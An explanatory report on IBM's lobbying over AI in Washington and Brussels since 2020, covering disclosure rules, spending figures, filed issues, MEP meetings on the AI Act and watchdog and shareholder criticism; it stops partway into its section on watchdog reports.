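# IBM's lobbying on AI in Washington and Brussels since 2020: spending, meetings and watchdog reports

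## What must IBM disclose about its lobbying?

IBM is an American technology company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) software, cloud services and computers, mainly to businesses and governments. Its government affairs staff in Washington and Brussels try to influence rules on AI, tax, trade, patents and many other subjects. This is legal in both places, but IBM has to report some of it. In the United States, it files reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a 1995 law covering organisations and firms that lobby the federal government. In the European Union, it keeps an entry in the Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence the EU's institutions. Both systems require IBM to report how much it spends on lobbying, but not how much of that spending relates to AI.

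### The American quarterly report

Under the LDA, a lobbyist is someone whom a client pays to make more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A company whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client. It must register if it has at least one such lobbyist and its lobbying spending exceeds a threshold. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*, the threshold since January 2025 has been $16,000 a quarter for an organisation with in-house lobbyists, and $3,500 a quarter in income from each client for an outside lobbying firm. The previous figures were $14,000 and $3,000, and the next inflation adjustment is due in January 2029. The threshold hardly matters for a company of IBM's size, but a small consultancy it hires can earn up to $3,500 a quarter from IBM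 without registering.

A registered company files a report (form LD-2) about 20 days after each quarter ends. The signature on IBM's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March is dated 20 April, the deadline.

Near the top of the form, a company with in-house lobbyists enters a single good-faith estimate of everything it spent on lobbying that quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, or ticks a box if the amount was under $5,000. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), the total includes salaries, office overheads, research done to prepare for meetings, fees to outside lobbying firms, and the share of trade association dues that the association spends on lobbying. It also includes the time of employees who are not lobbyists. If a chief executive flies to Washington once to see a senior official, the plane ticket and part of the executive's salary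 count, even though the executive would not be listed as a lobbyist.

Next to the total the filer ticks one of three accounting methods:

- Method A uses the LDA's own definitions. It leaves out lobbying of state governments and the cost of advertisements that urge the public to contact Congress.
- Method B uses the tax-law definition for charities and other non-profit bodies that report their lobbying to the tax authorities.
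- Method C uses the tax-law definition for businesses and trade associations.

The tax definitions include state and grassroots lobbying, and a filer who chooses them may not subtract it. They also cover fewer executive branch officials. So two companies that did the same things could report different totals, and a company that switched methods between years could show a rise or fall unrelated to its activity. A company that picks a tax method has to keep to it for the whole calendar year.

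The rest of the form has a separate page for each issue code, a three-letter label for a broad subject. On each page the filer describes the specific issues, ticks the houses of Congress and federal agencies contacted, and names the in-house lobbyists who worked on that subject. A new lobbyist's entry must also list any senior government or congressional post held in the previous 20 years. The description of specific issues must include more than a bill number, because the public should be able to understand it without looking anything up.

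IBM's report for early 2026 has six such pages: budget (BUD), the computer industry (CPI), labour (LBR), tax (TAX), trade (TRD) and intellectual property (CPT). AI appears on the computer industry page, in a list with cloud computing, encryption and quantum computing. That page also lists three lobbyists and eleven government bodies, including the Senate and the FBI. The codes only roughly indicate what a page covers. IBM's labour page, for instance, is about antitrust policy and merger rules.

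The form has no line for which officials the lobbyists met, whether the company wanted a bill to pass or fail, or how much it spent on each subject.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), based on 101 quarterly reports, estimates that filers could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports of $5,000 or more. About 2% of those were off by $10,000 or more. These findings suggest that the reported amounts are mostly accurate, but they offer less assurance that the reports are complete, because Congress did not ask GAO to establish whether filers had reported all the lobbying that took place. Filers have no legal duty to keep supporting documents, although the official guidance recommends keeping them for six years.

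### Communications that do not count

The statute lists 19 kinds of communication that are not lobbying contacts, including several that companies ordinarily use to argue about AI policy. The exclusions in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* include testimony to a congressional committee, speeches and articles addressed to the public, written comments in a public proceeding, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. An IBM executive who testifies to a Senate committee about how Congress should regulate AI has therefore not made a lobbying contact, and neither has a colleague who submits written comments in response to an agency's public call.

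Whether the law covers a conversation also depends on the official's rank. In the executive branch, it covers conversations with the President, the Vice President, White House staff, officials at the top levels of the departments, senior military officers and political appointees. A conversation with a career civil servant generally isn't covered, even if that person is drafting the policy.

The rules for spending differ slightly, because U.S. House of Representatives guidance treats an exempt communication as lobbying activity when it supports a contact that counts as lobbying. If IBM staff write testimony and then use the same material to brief senators in private, the company should presumably include at least part of the cost in its reported lobbying spending.

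### Counting the same dollar twice

Outside firms file a separate quarterly report for each client, showing what the client paid them. The client has to include the same fees in its own total, so adding the two together counts the fees twice.

Kamins Consulting, a Washington lobbying firm, reported $50,000 from IBM in every quarter from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2024, according to filings collected by the news organisation ProPublica. That comes to $850,000 over 17 quarters. If IBM followed the rules, its own reports for those quarters already include this money, and the correct total for IBM is the one it reported. The Kamins filings also name the outside lobbyists, which IBM's form does not, and list the issues they worked on.

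A trade association reports all its lobbying spending, including the part funded by members' dues. Each member with in-house lobbyists must also include the part of its dues spent on lobbying in its own total. The member's form does not show which associations received money or how much, an omission that some IBM shareholders later raised.

### The EU Transparency Register

The EU's current lobbying register is based on a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the European Commission (which proposes EU laws). Registration is nominally voluntary, but in practice a company that wants to lobby seriously has little choice, because Commissioners may not meet unregistered lobbyists and Parliament gives long-term access passes only to registered ones. A corporate group registers once for the parent company and the subsidiaries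 it controls.

Companies fill in their own entries in the EU Transparency Register and answer for their accuracy. They choose a cost band, such as €1.75 million to €1.999 million, which should cover a full year's EU lobbying. The register's *Guidelines* list the costs to include: staff, offices, campaigns and events, travel, outside consultants, and a proportionate part of membership fees. If a trade association spends 60% of its time on lobbying, its members should count 60% of what they pay it. Companies must also name each consultancy or law firm they hired to lobby and give a cost band for each.

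A company can raise its spending by more than €200,000 and stay within a band of that width, so small changes are invisible. The figure also covers the last financial year for which the company has closed its accounts, so an entry read in early 2026 may well describe 2024.

The company also states how many people lobby and what share of their time they spend on it, and the register converts this into full-time equivalents (FTE). Three employees who lobby for 40, 20 and 10 hours a week count as 1.75 FTE, based on a 40-hour week. The staff figures should be current when the entry is updated, so they can be from a different year than the costs in the same entry. The headcount must include everyone who holds a pass to the Parliament.

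Companies also list the EU laws and policies they try to influence, by title if possible. A company that lobbied on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act should name it rather than write "digital policy". But there is little consistency in how companies describe their issues, according to *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a training presentation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence. The presentation also notes that everything in the register is self-declared except the Parliament passes and the Commission meetings.

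The register also openly permits double counting. A company declares its payment to a consultancy as a cost, and the consultancy declares the same sum as revenue. The guidelines' stated reason is to avoid understating the money involved, which is reasonable as long as nobody adds the two figures together.

Many researchers get these data from LobbyFacts, a database that Corporate Europe Observatory runs with LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims. LobbyFacts copies the register and the Commission's lists of meetings, and keeps register entries going back to February 2012, so researchers can follow one company over time. Its owners have a clear point of view on lobbying, but the figures come from the companies themselves, and the database repeats any mistakes in them.

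### Published meetings

The EU, unlike the US, has a public list of individual meetings with lobbyists. Until the end of 2024 it covered European Commissioners, their personal staff and the directors-general who head the Commission's departments. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended the duty to all managers down to head of unit from 1 January 2025. Within two weeks of a meeting, they must publish its date, place and subject, the name of the organisation, and minutes with the main points and positions. They may meet only registered lobbyists.

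According to Soler's Euronews article *Big tech, banking, energy*, the change raised the number of officials covered from 400 to around 1,500. The estimate seems to come from Daniel Freund, a German Green member of the European Parliament. Bion's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* attributes a figure of 1,100 additional people to him. With nearly four times as many officials reporting, a company's count of meetings could rise in 2025 without any extra lobbying. Soler also wrote that only organisations spending over €1 million must disclose their lobbying budgets, but the register's guidelines contain no such threshold.

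The decision still does not cover spontaneous meetings, replies to a direct request from the Commission for information, or staff below head of unit. The Commission publishes the official's name but keeps the individual lobbyist's name private, while the American form gives only the lobbyist's name.

The European Parliament used to require only MEPs with a formal role to publish their meetings with lobbyists, chiefly committee chairs and the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs who negotiate a bill for their political groups. In 2023 it extended the duty to all MEPs, according to its announcement *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*. The Good Lobby's *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting* (2025) reported more than 30,000 published meetings in the first year of the Parliament elected in 2024, 314% more than in the same period five years earlier. The rule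 now covers MEPs' assistants, and since September 2025 Parliament's managers have also had to declare such meetings, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament staff in positions of responsibility must disclose any meetings* (2025).

The wider disclosure rules came too late to cover almost any of the lobbying over how the AI Act was written. Parliament settled its position on the Act in June 2023, before it widened the disclosure rule for MEPs, and the Act came into force in 2024, before the Commission widened its own. The wider rules do cover lobbying over how the EU carries out the Act and perhaps amends it.

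### Why there is no figure for AI

Suppose a company reports spending $1 million on lobbying in a quarter and lists four subjects: AI, tax, trade and patents. The form would look the same whether the company spent $900,000 on AI or $50,000, and it gives no basis for assuming an equal split of $250,000 per subject.

Counting lobbyists does not help much in estimating what IBM spends on AI lobbying. The US form gives their names but not their hours or salaries, and the spending total also includes office rent, outside fees and association dues. Even a separate dollar figure for each issue code would not isolate AI spending, because IBM lists AI with cloud and quantum computing under one code. Kamins put an AI bill, S. 3312, under trade in its filings for IBM in late 2023 and early 2024. The EU register is vaguer still. It gives one cost band for the year and a list of laws, but does not show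 how much was spent on each law.

If a company hired an outside firm to lobby only on AI, the firm's report would show how much the company spent on AI lobbying under that contract. IBM's contract with Kamins does not isolate AI spending in this way, because the firm also lobbied for IBM on trade and education.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Suppose the same company reports $1.3 million in the next quarter, just as a new AI bill appears on its list. The extra $300,000 could be spending on the bill, but it may just come from an annual membership invoice, because a company must count the lobbying share of its association dues in the quarter in which it pays them.

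## How much has IBM spent in Washington, and which AI issues has it named?

IBM spent $5 million to $6 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in a typical year in the early 2020s. Its spending then fell to about $3.6 million in 2025 and $1.8 million in the first nine months of 2026. IBM has lobbied on AI since at least 2020, but since spring 2025 it has described that lobbying in far fewer words.

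### Yearly totals

IBM reports by quarter, so a yearly total means adding four reports. For 2021 to 2024 there is a shortcut, because John Chevedden, a shareholder campaigning for fuller disclosure, has published running totals that start in 2010. Chevedden, in *Stockholder Alert*, put IBM's federal lobbying at $72,668,000 for 2010 to 2023, including $11,560,000 for 2022 and 2023. A year later Chevedden (2025), in *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103*, gave $78,198,000 for 2010 to 2024, including $22,240,000 for 2021 to 2024. Subtraction isolates two of the years:

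- 2024: $78,198,000 − $72,668,000 = $5,530,000
- 2021: $22,240,000 − $11,560,000 − $5,530,000 = $5,150,000

IBM rounds each quarterly amount to the nearest $10,000, so rounding could put a yearly total off by up to $20,000.

IBM's spending in 2022 is harder to separate from its spending in 2023. A shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network, gives a total of $67 million for 2010 to 2022. Chevedden's figures imply $61,108,000 up to the end of 2021, which is consistent with the $61 million in another proposal that PRI hosts. If the $67 million figure is exact, that leaves $5.89 million for 2022 and $5.67 million for 2023.

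But the $67 million is rounded, and it could be off by $500,000 either way if it was rounded to the nearest million. It may instead have been rounded down. A resolution on the website of ICCR, a coalition of faith-based investors, gives $72 million for 2010 to 2023, although Chevedden's exact total would round to $73 million. If the $67 million was also rounded down, the true figure could be almost $68 million, and IBM spent less in 2023 than in 2022. That would be a little surprising, since Congress began to pay close attention to AI in 2023.

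The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Kadoa, a data vendor, which puts IBM's lobbying at $3.6 million and, through September, $1.8 million.

| Period | IBM's federal lobbying, all subjects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No separate figure; average for 2010–2020 was $5.09 million a year | Subtraction from Chevedden's totals |
| 2021 | $5.15 million | Subtraction from Chevedden's totals |
| 2022 | $5.4 million to $6.9 million | Subtraction, using the rounded $67 million |
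| 2023 | $4.7 million to $6.2 million | Subtraction, using the rounded $67 million |
| 2024 | $5.53 million | Subtraction from Chevedden's totals |
| 2025 | About $3.6 million | Kadoa |
| January–September 2026 | About $1.8 million | Kadoa |

The amounts for 2022 and 2023 must add up to $11.56 million, so if one is near the top of its range, the other is near the bottom.

The two sources disagree about 2024, for which Kadoa gives $5.2 million. The shareholder's figure may count outside firms' fees twice. Kamins Consulting's fees alone would explain $200,000 of the difference if the firm charged its usual $50,000 a quarter all year. Kadoa may just as easily have missed an amended report. IBM publishes its totals for the last six calendar years on its website, and these are a better source for an exact figure than subtraction.

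### The fall since mid-2025

IBM's lobbying spending fell slightly in early 2025, then rose. It reported $1.10 million for the last quarter of 2024, according to *Lobbying Update*, a notice of the filing from the data company Quiver Quantitative. Similar notices from the company give $1.04 million for the first quarter of 2025 and $1.22 million for the second.

IBM spent $2.26 million in the first two quarters of 2025. If its total for the year was $3.6 million, it spent about $1.34 million in the second half, an average of $670,000 a quarter. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $1.8 million, an average of $600,000 a quarter. IBM therefore seems to have cut its spending in the second half of 2025 and kept it lower since. Spending fell 31% or 35% from 2024 to 2025, depending on which figure for 2024 is right.

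The form has no place to explain why spending changed. IBM named seven in-house lobbyists in its report for the last quarter of 2025 and five in the next one, but the big drop in spending came earlier. Some of the movement between quarters may have nothing to do with policy. IBM says that at least once a year it invites executives from its offices around the country to Washington for two days of briefings and meetings with members of Congress. Its quarterly reports include the time and expenses of staff who do grassroots lobbying. A large event could raise one quarter's total, but it could hardly explain more than a year of lower spending.

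IBM is now a fairly small spender among companies that lobby on AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is more than IBM spent in nine months. The largest technology companies spent more than Anthropic. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reported that eleven big technology, social media and AI companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million between January and June 2026, though this total probably counts some association dues twice. At $600,000 a quarter, IBM would have spent about $1.2 million over the same period.

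IBM's in-house lobbyists are also a small share of those working on AI. *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. IBM named four in-house lobbyists on the technology page of its lobbying filing for the last quarter of 2025.

These dollar figures cover every subject, so IBM could have spent more on AI in 2025 even as its total fell.

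### AI in the filings from 2020 to early 2025

IBM's lobbying filings are more specific than its own summary of its recent lobbying, which doesn't mention AI by name. The summary lists technology policy, with research, cybersecurity, privacy, health technology and procurement as examples, followed by budgets, patents, defence, education, finance, labour, tax and trade.

Kamins provides the longest continuous record. It named AI in every quarterly filing it made for IBM from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2024, and also in late 2019, according to copies collected by ProPublica. Its 2020 filings also listed blockchain, 5G, quantum computing and reform of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. They also named the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a coordinated federal programme of AI research and became law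 in January 2021.

For the next eleven quarters, Kamins named no AI bill. In the last quarter of 2023, it added S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which would have required risk assessments and transparency reports for some AI systems. Kadoa's summary of IBM's lobbying lists both this bill and the CREATE AI Act of 2023, which would have given researchers access to computing power and data through a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource.

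Kamins used the same sentence about technology in five consecutive filings from early 2023 to early 2024, and its fee did not change, even as AI became a major subject in Congress. Because a fixed retainer and a reused sentence would not reflect changes in workload, the filings don't show how much time the firm spent on AI in that period.

In its filings, Kamins reported approaching only the Senate and the House on AI, but on education, and for a time on trade, it also reported approaching the White House. ProPublica lists two lobbyists on the contract since 2013: Scott Kamins, a former deputy assistant secretary of state for legislative affairs, and Jeff Burton, who once ran outreach for Eric Cantor, then a Republican leader in the House.

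IBM has hired other firms too. ProPublica's *Lobbying by IBM Corporation* names three lobbyists on another contract, including Kyle Klein, who was staff director of the House Homeland Security Committee until June 2023. ProPublica's *Lobbying by International Business Machines Corporation (IBM)* lists a further contract, under which lobbyists worked on defence authorisation and spending bills for 2019 and 2020. Defence bills often contain AI provisions, and Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of one, but the title of a defence bill does not show whether a firm lobbied on its AI provisions.

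IBM's own reports were most detailed in late 2024 and early 2025. Its report for the last quarter of 2024 included an entry on the federal government's adoption of AI that named S. 4495, a bill on how agencies should evaluate and buy AI systems, according to the text in Quiver Quantitative's notice. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

For the first quarter of 2025, the filing text that Quiver Quantitative published includes:

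- general-purpose AI and foundation models, meaning large models that developers can adapt to many tasks
- open-source AI
- regulatory guidance on AI
- AI security and AI bias
- AI and the workforce
- the federal government's own use of AI

On its budget page, IBM also listed funding for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models.

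Nearly all of this was gone one quarter later. In Quiver Quantitative's second-quarter text, the list that opens the technology page mentions AI only as "Artificial Intelligence", followed by cloud computing, encryption, quantum computing and government IT. The budget page no longer mentions either AI programme.

IBM seems to have cut open-source AI and bias from its list that spring to shorten the text, not because it lost interest in them. At the same time, it shortened the heading of the technology page, removing references to research, cybersecurity, privacy, health IT and procurement. The government renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, which may be why IBM removed that name. IBM's total spending also rose by 17% in the quarter when it cut the list.

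### The report for January to March 2026

The technology page of IBM's *Lobbying Report* for the first quarter of 2026 lists three AI items. The first is just "Artificial Intelligence," which could cover anything from government purchasing to a federal ban on state AI laws. The second is the AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. The third is the AI Diffusion rule, an export control on advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable models. IBM named two quantum computing bills but no AI bills.

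The page lists Jeffrey Brown, Mason Molesky and Ryan Hagemann as lobbyists. Brown is also the only lobbyist on the budget page, and the other two appear nowhere else in the report. Any or all of the three could have handled AI.

Besides both houses of Congress, IBM listed nine executive bodies on this page:

- the Commerce Department, and separately three agencies within it: NIST, the International Trade Administration and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration
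- the Executive Office of the President and its Office of Science and Technology Policy
- the State Department
- the Director of National Intelligence
- the FBI

IBM may not have lobbied all eleven bodies on AI. NIST is an obvious place to discuss the AI framework, but it also writes standards for encryption that quantum computers cannot break, another issue IBM listed. The FBI has a long-standing interest in encryption.

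The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is the oddest item. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, and promised a replacement. IBM still listed the rule in the last quarter of 2025 and again in early 2026. It may have been lobbying on the replacement under the old name, which would be legitimate, but there are signs that IBM left the old text in place.

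IBM's *Lobbying Report* for the last quarter of 2025 has the same technology paragraph as the report for early 2026, except that it also lists H.R. 2683, the Remote Access Security Act. That bill would extend export controls to foreign customers who use restricted technology remotely, for example through the cloud. When IBM dropped the bill from the technology page, it added "export controls" to the trade page. Michael DiPaula-Coyle was no longer listed on the technology page but remained on the trade page. IBM seems to have moved its export control work from one page to the other and forgotten to move the AI Diffusion rule, although the filings aren't enough to confirm this.

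IBM does seem to update the names and agencies. Between the two reports, it removed the White House Office, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security from the technology page. It added the State Department, the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI, NIST and the telecommunications agency. The agency list is therefore probably a better guide than the issue descriptions to what IBM did in a given quarter. However, IBM listed the NIST framework in late 2025 without naming NIST among the bodies it contacted. It may have discussed the framework with the Commerce Department instead.

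Kadoa's summary also lists S. 3062, the GUARD Act, an AI bill that would restrict children's use of AI companion chatbots. IBM did not name it in either of these two reports. IBM could have named it in a later report, or Kadoa could have matched the number to the wrong bill, since Congress restarts bill numbering every two years.

### Subjects without positions

IBM has also listed the NO FAKES Act in its lobbying reports. The bill would give people a right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness, including copies made with AI. The entry doesn't show whether IBM supported the bill, opposed it, or asked for an exemption and otherwise stayed neutral. A technology company might oppose such a bill, for instance if it feared liability for what customers made with its software.

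IBM's position on the draft is known only because the company welcomed the draft in a separate public statement. The statement leaves some doubt about what IBM's lobbyists asked for, because a company can publicly welcome a draft and still seek changes to it in private. For S. 3312, Kamins's filings show only that IBM paid a firm that lobbied on the bill for at least two quarters, not whether IBM wanted it to pass.

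## What has IBM declared in Brussels, and whom has it met about AI?

IBM declared EU lobbying costs of €1.75 million to €1.999 million for 2020, covering all subjects. Its latest declaration as of December 2025 was in the same range. IBM met Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP), about AI in November 2024 and again in March 2026, two days before a scheduled committee vote on changes to the AI Act. Parliament's records list the subject of those meetings but not what IBM asked for. IBM has stated its aims more fully in Germany's lobbying register.

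### Costs and staff

IBM has been in the EU Transparency Register since January 2009, under the number 7721359944-96. An archived copy of its entry, LobbyFacts' *IBM Corporation (IBM)*, has data up to 19 September 2021. In addition to its costs for 2020, IBM declared ten people who lobbied the EU institutions, equivalent to 6.75 full-time staff. Four people held passes to the European Parliament.

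The costs were between €259,000 and €296,000 per full-time-equivalent staff member. They cover more than pay, so these figures are not what IBM paid its lobbyists.

IBM reported total spending of €1.75 million to €2 million in its most recent EU filing, according to a statement that was on its website in December 2025. IBM did not name the year, but the figure was probably for 2024 at the latest because of the register's time lag.

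IBM could have raised its costs by up to €249,999, or 14%, between the two filings without leaving the band. That would pay for almost one more full-time lobbyist at the 2020 average cost. Prices also rose over those years, so the same money may have bought IBM less lobbying.

The German register is much more precise, with spending bands only €10,000 wide. IBM's German subsidiary has to report there what it spends on lobbying the federal parliament (the Bundestag) and the federal government. For 2023 it declared €810,001 to €820,000 and 3.02 full-time-equivalent staff, according to Lobbyregister's *IBM Deutschland GmbH* (2025). For 2024 it declared €980,001 to €990,000 and 3.57 staff, according to Lobbyregister's *IBM Deutschland GmbH* (2026). Spending therefore rose by about €170,000, or 21%, in one year, an increase that could have stayed within a single band in Brussels.

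IBM's lobbying spending in Washington fell by about a third in 2025. A similar cut in Brussels would be large enough to show in IBM's declared spending there, taking it below €1.4 million. But the filing IBM cited in December 2025 was made too early to include that year's costs, so it doesn't show whether IBM also cut spending in Brussels.

### Did IBM declare too much?

LobbyFacts attached warnings to IBM's 2020 costs and staff numbers, calling both figures "extraordinarily high" and saying IBM may have over-declared them. The warnings seem to be automatic, since the same two appear in LobbyFacts' entry for the *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, a technology trade association that declared only €400,000 to €499,999 and four full-time equivalent staff for 2018.

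IBM's page also has a warning in the opposite direction, that an organisation with Parliament passes is very unlikely to spend less than €10,000 on lobbying. This is true but irrelevant to IBM, which declared at least €1.75 million, so the warning must have been added without checking IBM's figures.

In the German register, IBM Deutschland's costs for 2024 come to about €276,000 per FTE, in the middle of the range for IBM's EU entry. The two registers have different rules, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that IBM inflated its EU costs.

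### The 124 Commission meetings

The archived page also gives a total of 124 meetings between IBM and the European Commission. This figure is not specific to 2020 or to the AI Act.

The Commission has published its high-level meetings with lobbyists since December 2014, so the total covers almost seven years, an average of about 18 meetings a year. IBM was in frequent contact with the Commission compared with the trade association CCIA, which had 49 meetings on its archived page. But the total covers every subject that IBM raised, and some of the meetings were presumably about tax, privacy or cybersecurity.

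The count ends five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most of the negotiations on the Act, which Parliament adopted in March 2024. Officials had already been working on AI policy for several years by the time of the proposal, and IBM may well have discussed it with them. A researcher would have to go through the Commission's own lists to find out how many of the meetings were about AI.

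### The EU files that IBM listed

In the same entry, IBM listed 20 EU laws, proposals and policies that it followed. Only one, the Commission's 2018 strategy paper *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, has AI in its title. The rest include the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, a proposed tax on digital services, several cybersecurity laws and energy rules for servers. A few of the others also relate to AI. For example, the funding programmes Horizon Europe and Digital Europe pay for AI research and its use in industry, among many other things.

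The AI Act is missing from IBM's list, probably because IBM wrote the list before the Commission proposed the Act. The newest proposals on the list date from December 2020, and an entry with costs for 2020 would normally date from 2021, so IBM most likely last updated the list in early 2021. Some items were already badly out of date. For example, IBM still listed the General Data Protection Regulation as a proposal from 2012, although the EU had adopted it in 2016. IBM also described the list as non-exhaustive, so the absence of a file is poor evidence that IBM took no interest in it.

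### Meetings with MEPs

IBM met the MEP Michael McNamara on 21 November 2024. The recorded subject was "Introductory meeting and AI Act Implementation". This is the first of two meetings with IBM listed in *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026), a page on MP of the Week, which republishes Parliament's meeting records. McNamara co-chairs Parliament's working group on implementing and enforcing the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026).

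Over the next three weeks McNamara also held introductory meetings on AI with Meta, Qualcomm, Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The subject of the second meeting, on 16 March 2026, was the "AI Omnibus", a proposal that would delay some of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and simplify other parts of the Act. It was part of a wider set of changes meant to simplify EU digital rules. The proposal's two rapporteurs were McNamara, for the civil liberties committee, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP, for the internal market committee.

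The two committees were due to adopt their position on 18 March, according to the European Parliament's *The Week Ahead 16* (2026). IBM's meeting was the last of McNamara's published meetings on the proposal before the day of the vote. That was late to ask for changes to the committees' text, since MEPs usually settle most compromises before they vote. But the rapporteurs also represent Parliament in the later negotiations with the member states, and IBM may have had those in mind.

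As rapporteur, McNamara published 19 meetings about the proposal between February and April 2026. The other participants included banks, broadcasters, doctors, a civil liberties group, Adobe and OpenAI. IBM's meeting was one of eight that took place on the day of the vote or later.

Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and Parliament passed the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. McNamara's list has only a subject line for each meeting. It doesn't show whether IBM wanted a longer delay, a shorter one or something else, so there is no way to compare IBM's requests with the final text.

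Brando Benifei and Axel Voss were shadow rapporteurs on the proposal. MP of the Week's *Brando BENIFEI* (2026) lists no meeting that names IBM between late October 2024 and the end of May 2026. MP of the Week's *Axel VOSS* (2026) lists none between late October 2024 and 24 November 2025, the date of its latest entry. Voss didn't become shadow rapporteur until February 2026, so that list can't show whether IBM met him in that role.

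Voss's list also shows how IBM's interests could reach an MEP through a trade association. IBM Deutschland belongs to Bitkom, the German digital industry association. Bitkom had three separate meetings with Voss about copyright and generative AI between November 2024 and May 2025, while he was writing a Parliament report on the subject. It also attended two large events he held on the report, one of which, on 1 September 2025, is listed as a single meeting with more than 120 organisations. IBM is not listed for either event. Bitkom has many other members, and IBM may not have agreed with everything Bitkom told Voss.

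### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

In 2024 and 2025, independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, co-chaired the working group on the code's copyright rules and published a list of meetings about the code.

Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* runs from November 2024 to June 2025. It includes two meetings with OpenAI and others with Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Adobe, Midjourney, Hugging Face and Alibaba, but none with IBM itself. Bitkom is listed on 3 June 2025, for a presentation of the third draft.

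IBM's name appears once, in an academic's affiliation. On 21 January 2025 Peukert discussed the scope and purpose of the code with Hilde Kühne, whose affiliation was listed as the University of Tübingen and "MIT-IBM", apparently a reference to the research laboratory IBM runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A professor linked to a joint laboratory does not necessarily speak for the company that helps fund it, so it would be wrong to count this as an IBM lobbying meeting without further evidence.

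The list covers one co-chair and one part of the code. It leaves out the plenary meetings and workshops that the Commission hosted and the other chairs' meetings, which IBM could have taken part in.

### What IBM has asked for

On 13 March 2024, the day Parliament adopted the AI Act, IBM (2024) issued a press release calling the law a "much-needed framework" and praising its risk-based approach, which applies stricter rules to riskier uses of AI. The praise doesn't show which amendments IBM had wanted.

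The German register is more useful here, because companies use it to describe what they want from particular laws. In Lobbyregister's *Praxistaugliche nationale Implementierung des EU AI Acts* (2025), IBM Deutschland begins by supporting the AI Act's risk-based approach, open AI innovation and a fair division of liability between a system's developer and the company that puts it on the market. IBM does not explain there what division it considers fair.

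It then makes two requests. The first is that the European technical standards for the Act should be largely identical to those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A company that follows the EU's official standards can generally presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover. If those standards matched the ISO's, a company like IBM could design a product once and sell it in many countries, without the separate compliance process for Europe that different standards might require.

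The second request is for the Commission and its AI Office to start discussions on codes of practice soon, so that companies have time to carry them out. This made sense in June 2024, when IBM first registered its aims on the Act. But the request was still in the entry in April 2026, although Peukert had discussed the final version of the general-purpose code with governments in June 2025. By then the entry also had a link to a German bill from September 2025. IBM seems to have updated one part of the entry and left old text in another, as with the AI Diffusion rule in its American reports.

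IBM's wider aims for EU digital policy are in Lobbyregister's *Fokus auf einem wettbewerbsfähigen und digitalpolitischen Programm der EU-Kommission* (2026). It wants the EU to:

- treat open source as the first option
- base new laws on evidence about their likely effects
- develop standards in an open and collaborative way
- work with the United States on a shared governance agenda for AI, quantum computing and semiconductors

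IBM also opposes "sovereignty" requirements in a planned EU security certificate for cloud services. It especially objects to rules based on where a provider has its headquarters, which it argues would fragment the market and limit customers' choice. As an American cloud provider, IBM has a commercial interest in the outcome. It probably also has a commercial interest in the wider use of AI in German courts and public offices, which it supports, since it sells AI to governments.

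The register also records some of the papers IBM sent to politicians. On 14 March 2025, IBM sent members of the Bundestag a three-page paper on the AI Act, along with others on quantum computing, defence and public administration. Germany had held a federal election about three weeks earlier, and the parties were negotiating a new government. IBM was probably trying to influence the new government's whole programme, including its policy on the AI Act.

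## What have watchdogs and shareholders said about IBM's lobbying?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have published a series of reports on technology lobbying in Brussels since 2021, but IBM is a minor subject in most of them. The two groups ranked it among the industry's ten biggest lobbying spenders in 2021. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory identified four IBM representatives on the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. Some IBM shareholders have pressed the company about its payments to trade associations. Their proposal for a full lobbying report won 48.1% of the vote in 2023, but only 18.9% in 2025.

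### IBM's place among the big spenders

*The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the whole technology industry was spending more than €97 million a year on lobbying the EU, more than any other sector. The estimate covers companies and associations in the Transparency Register with an interest in digital policy, but excludes firms mainly in other industries. It uses the lowest figure in each cost band.

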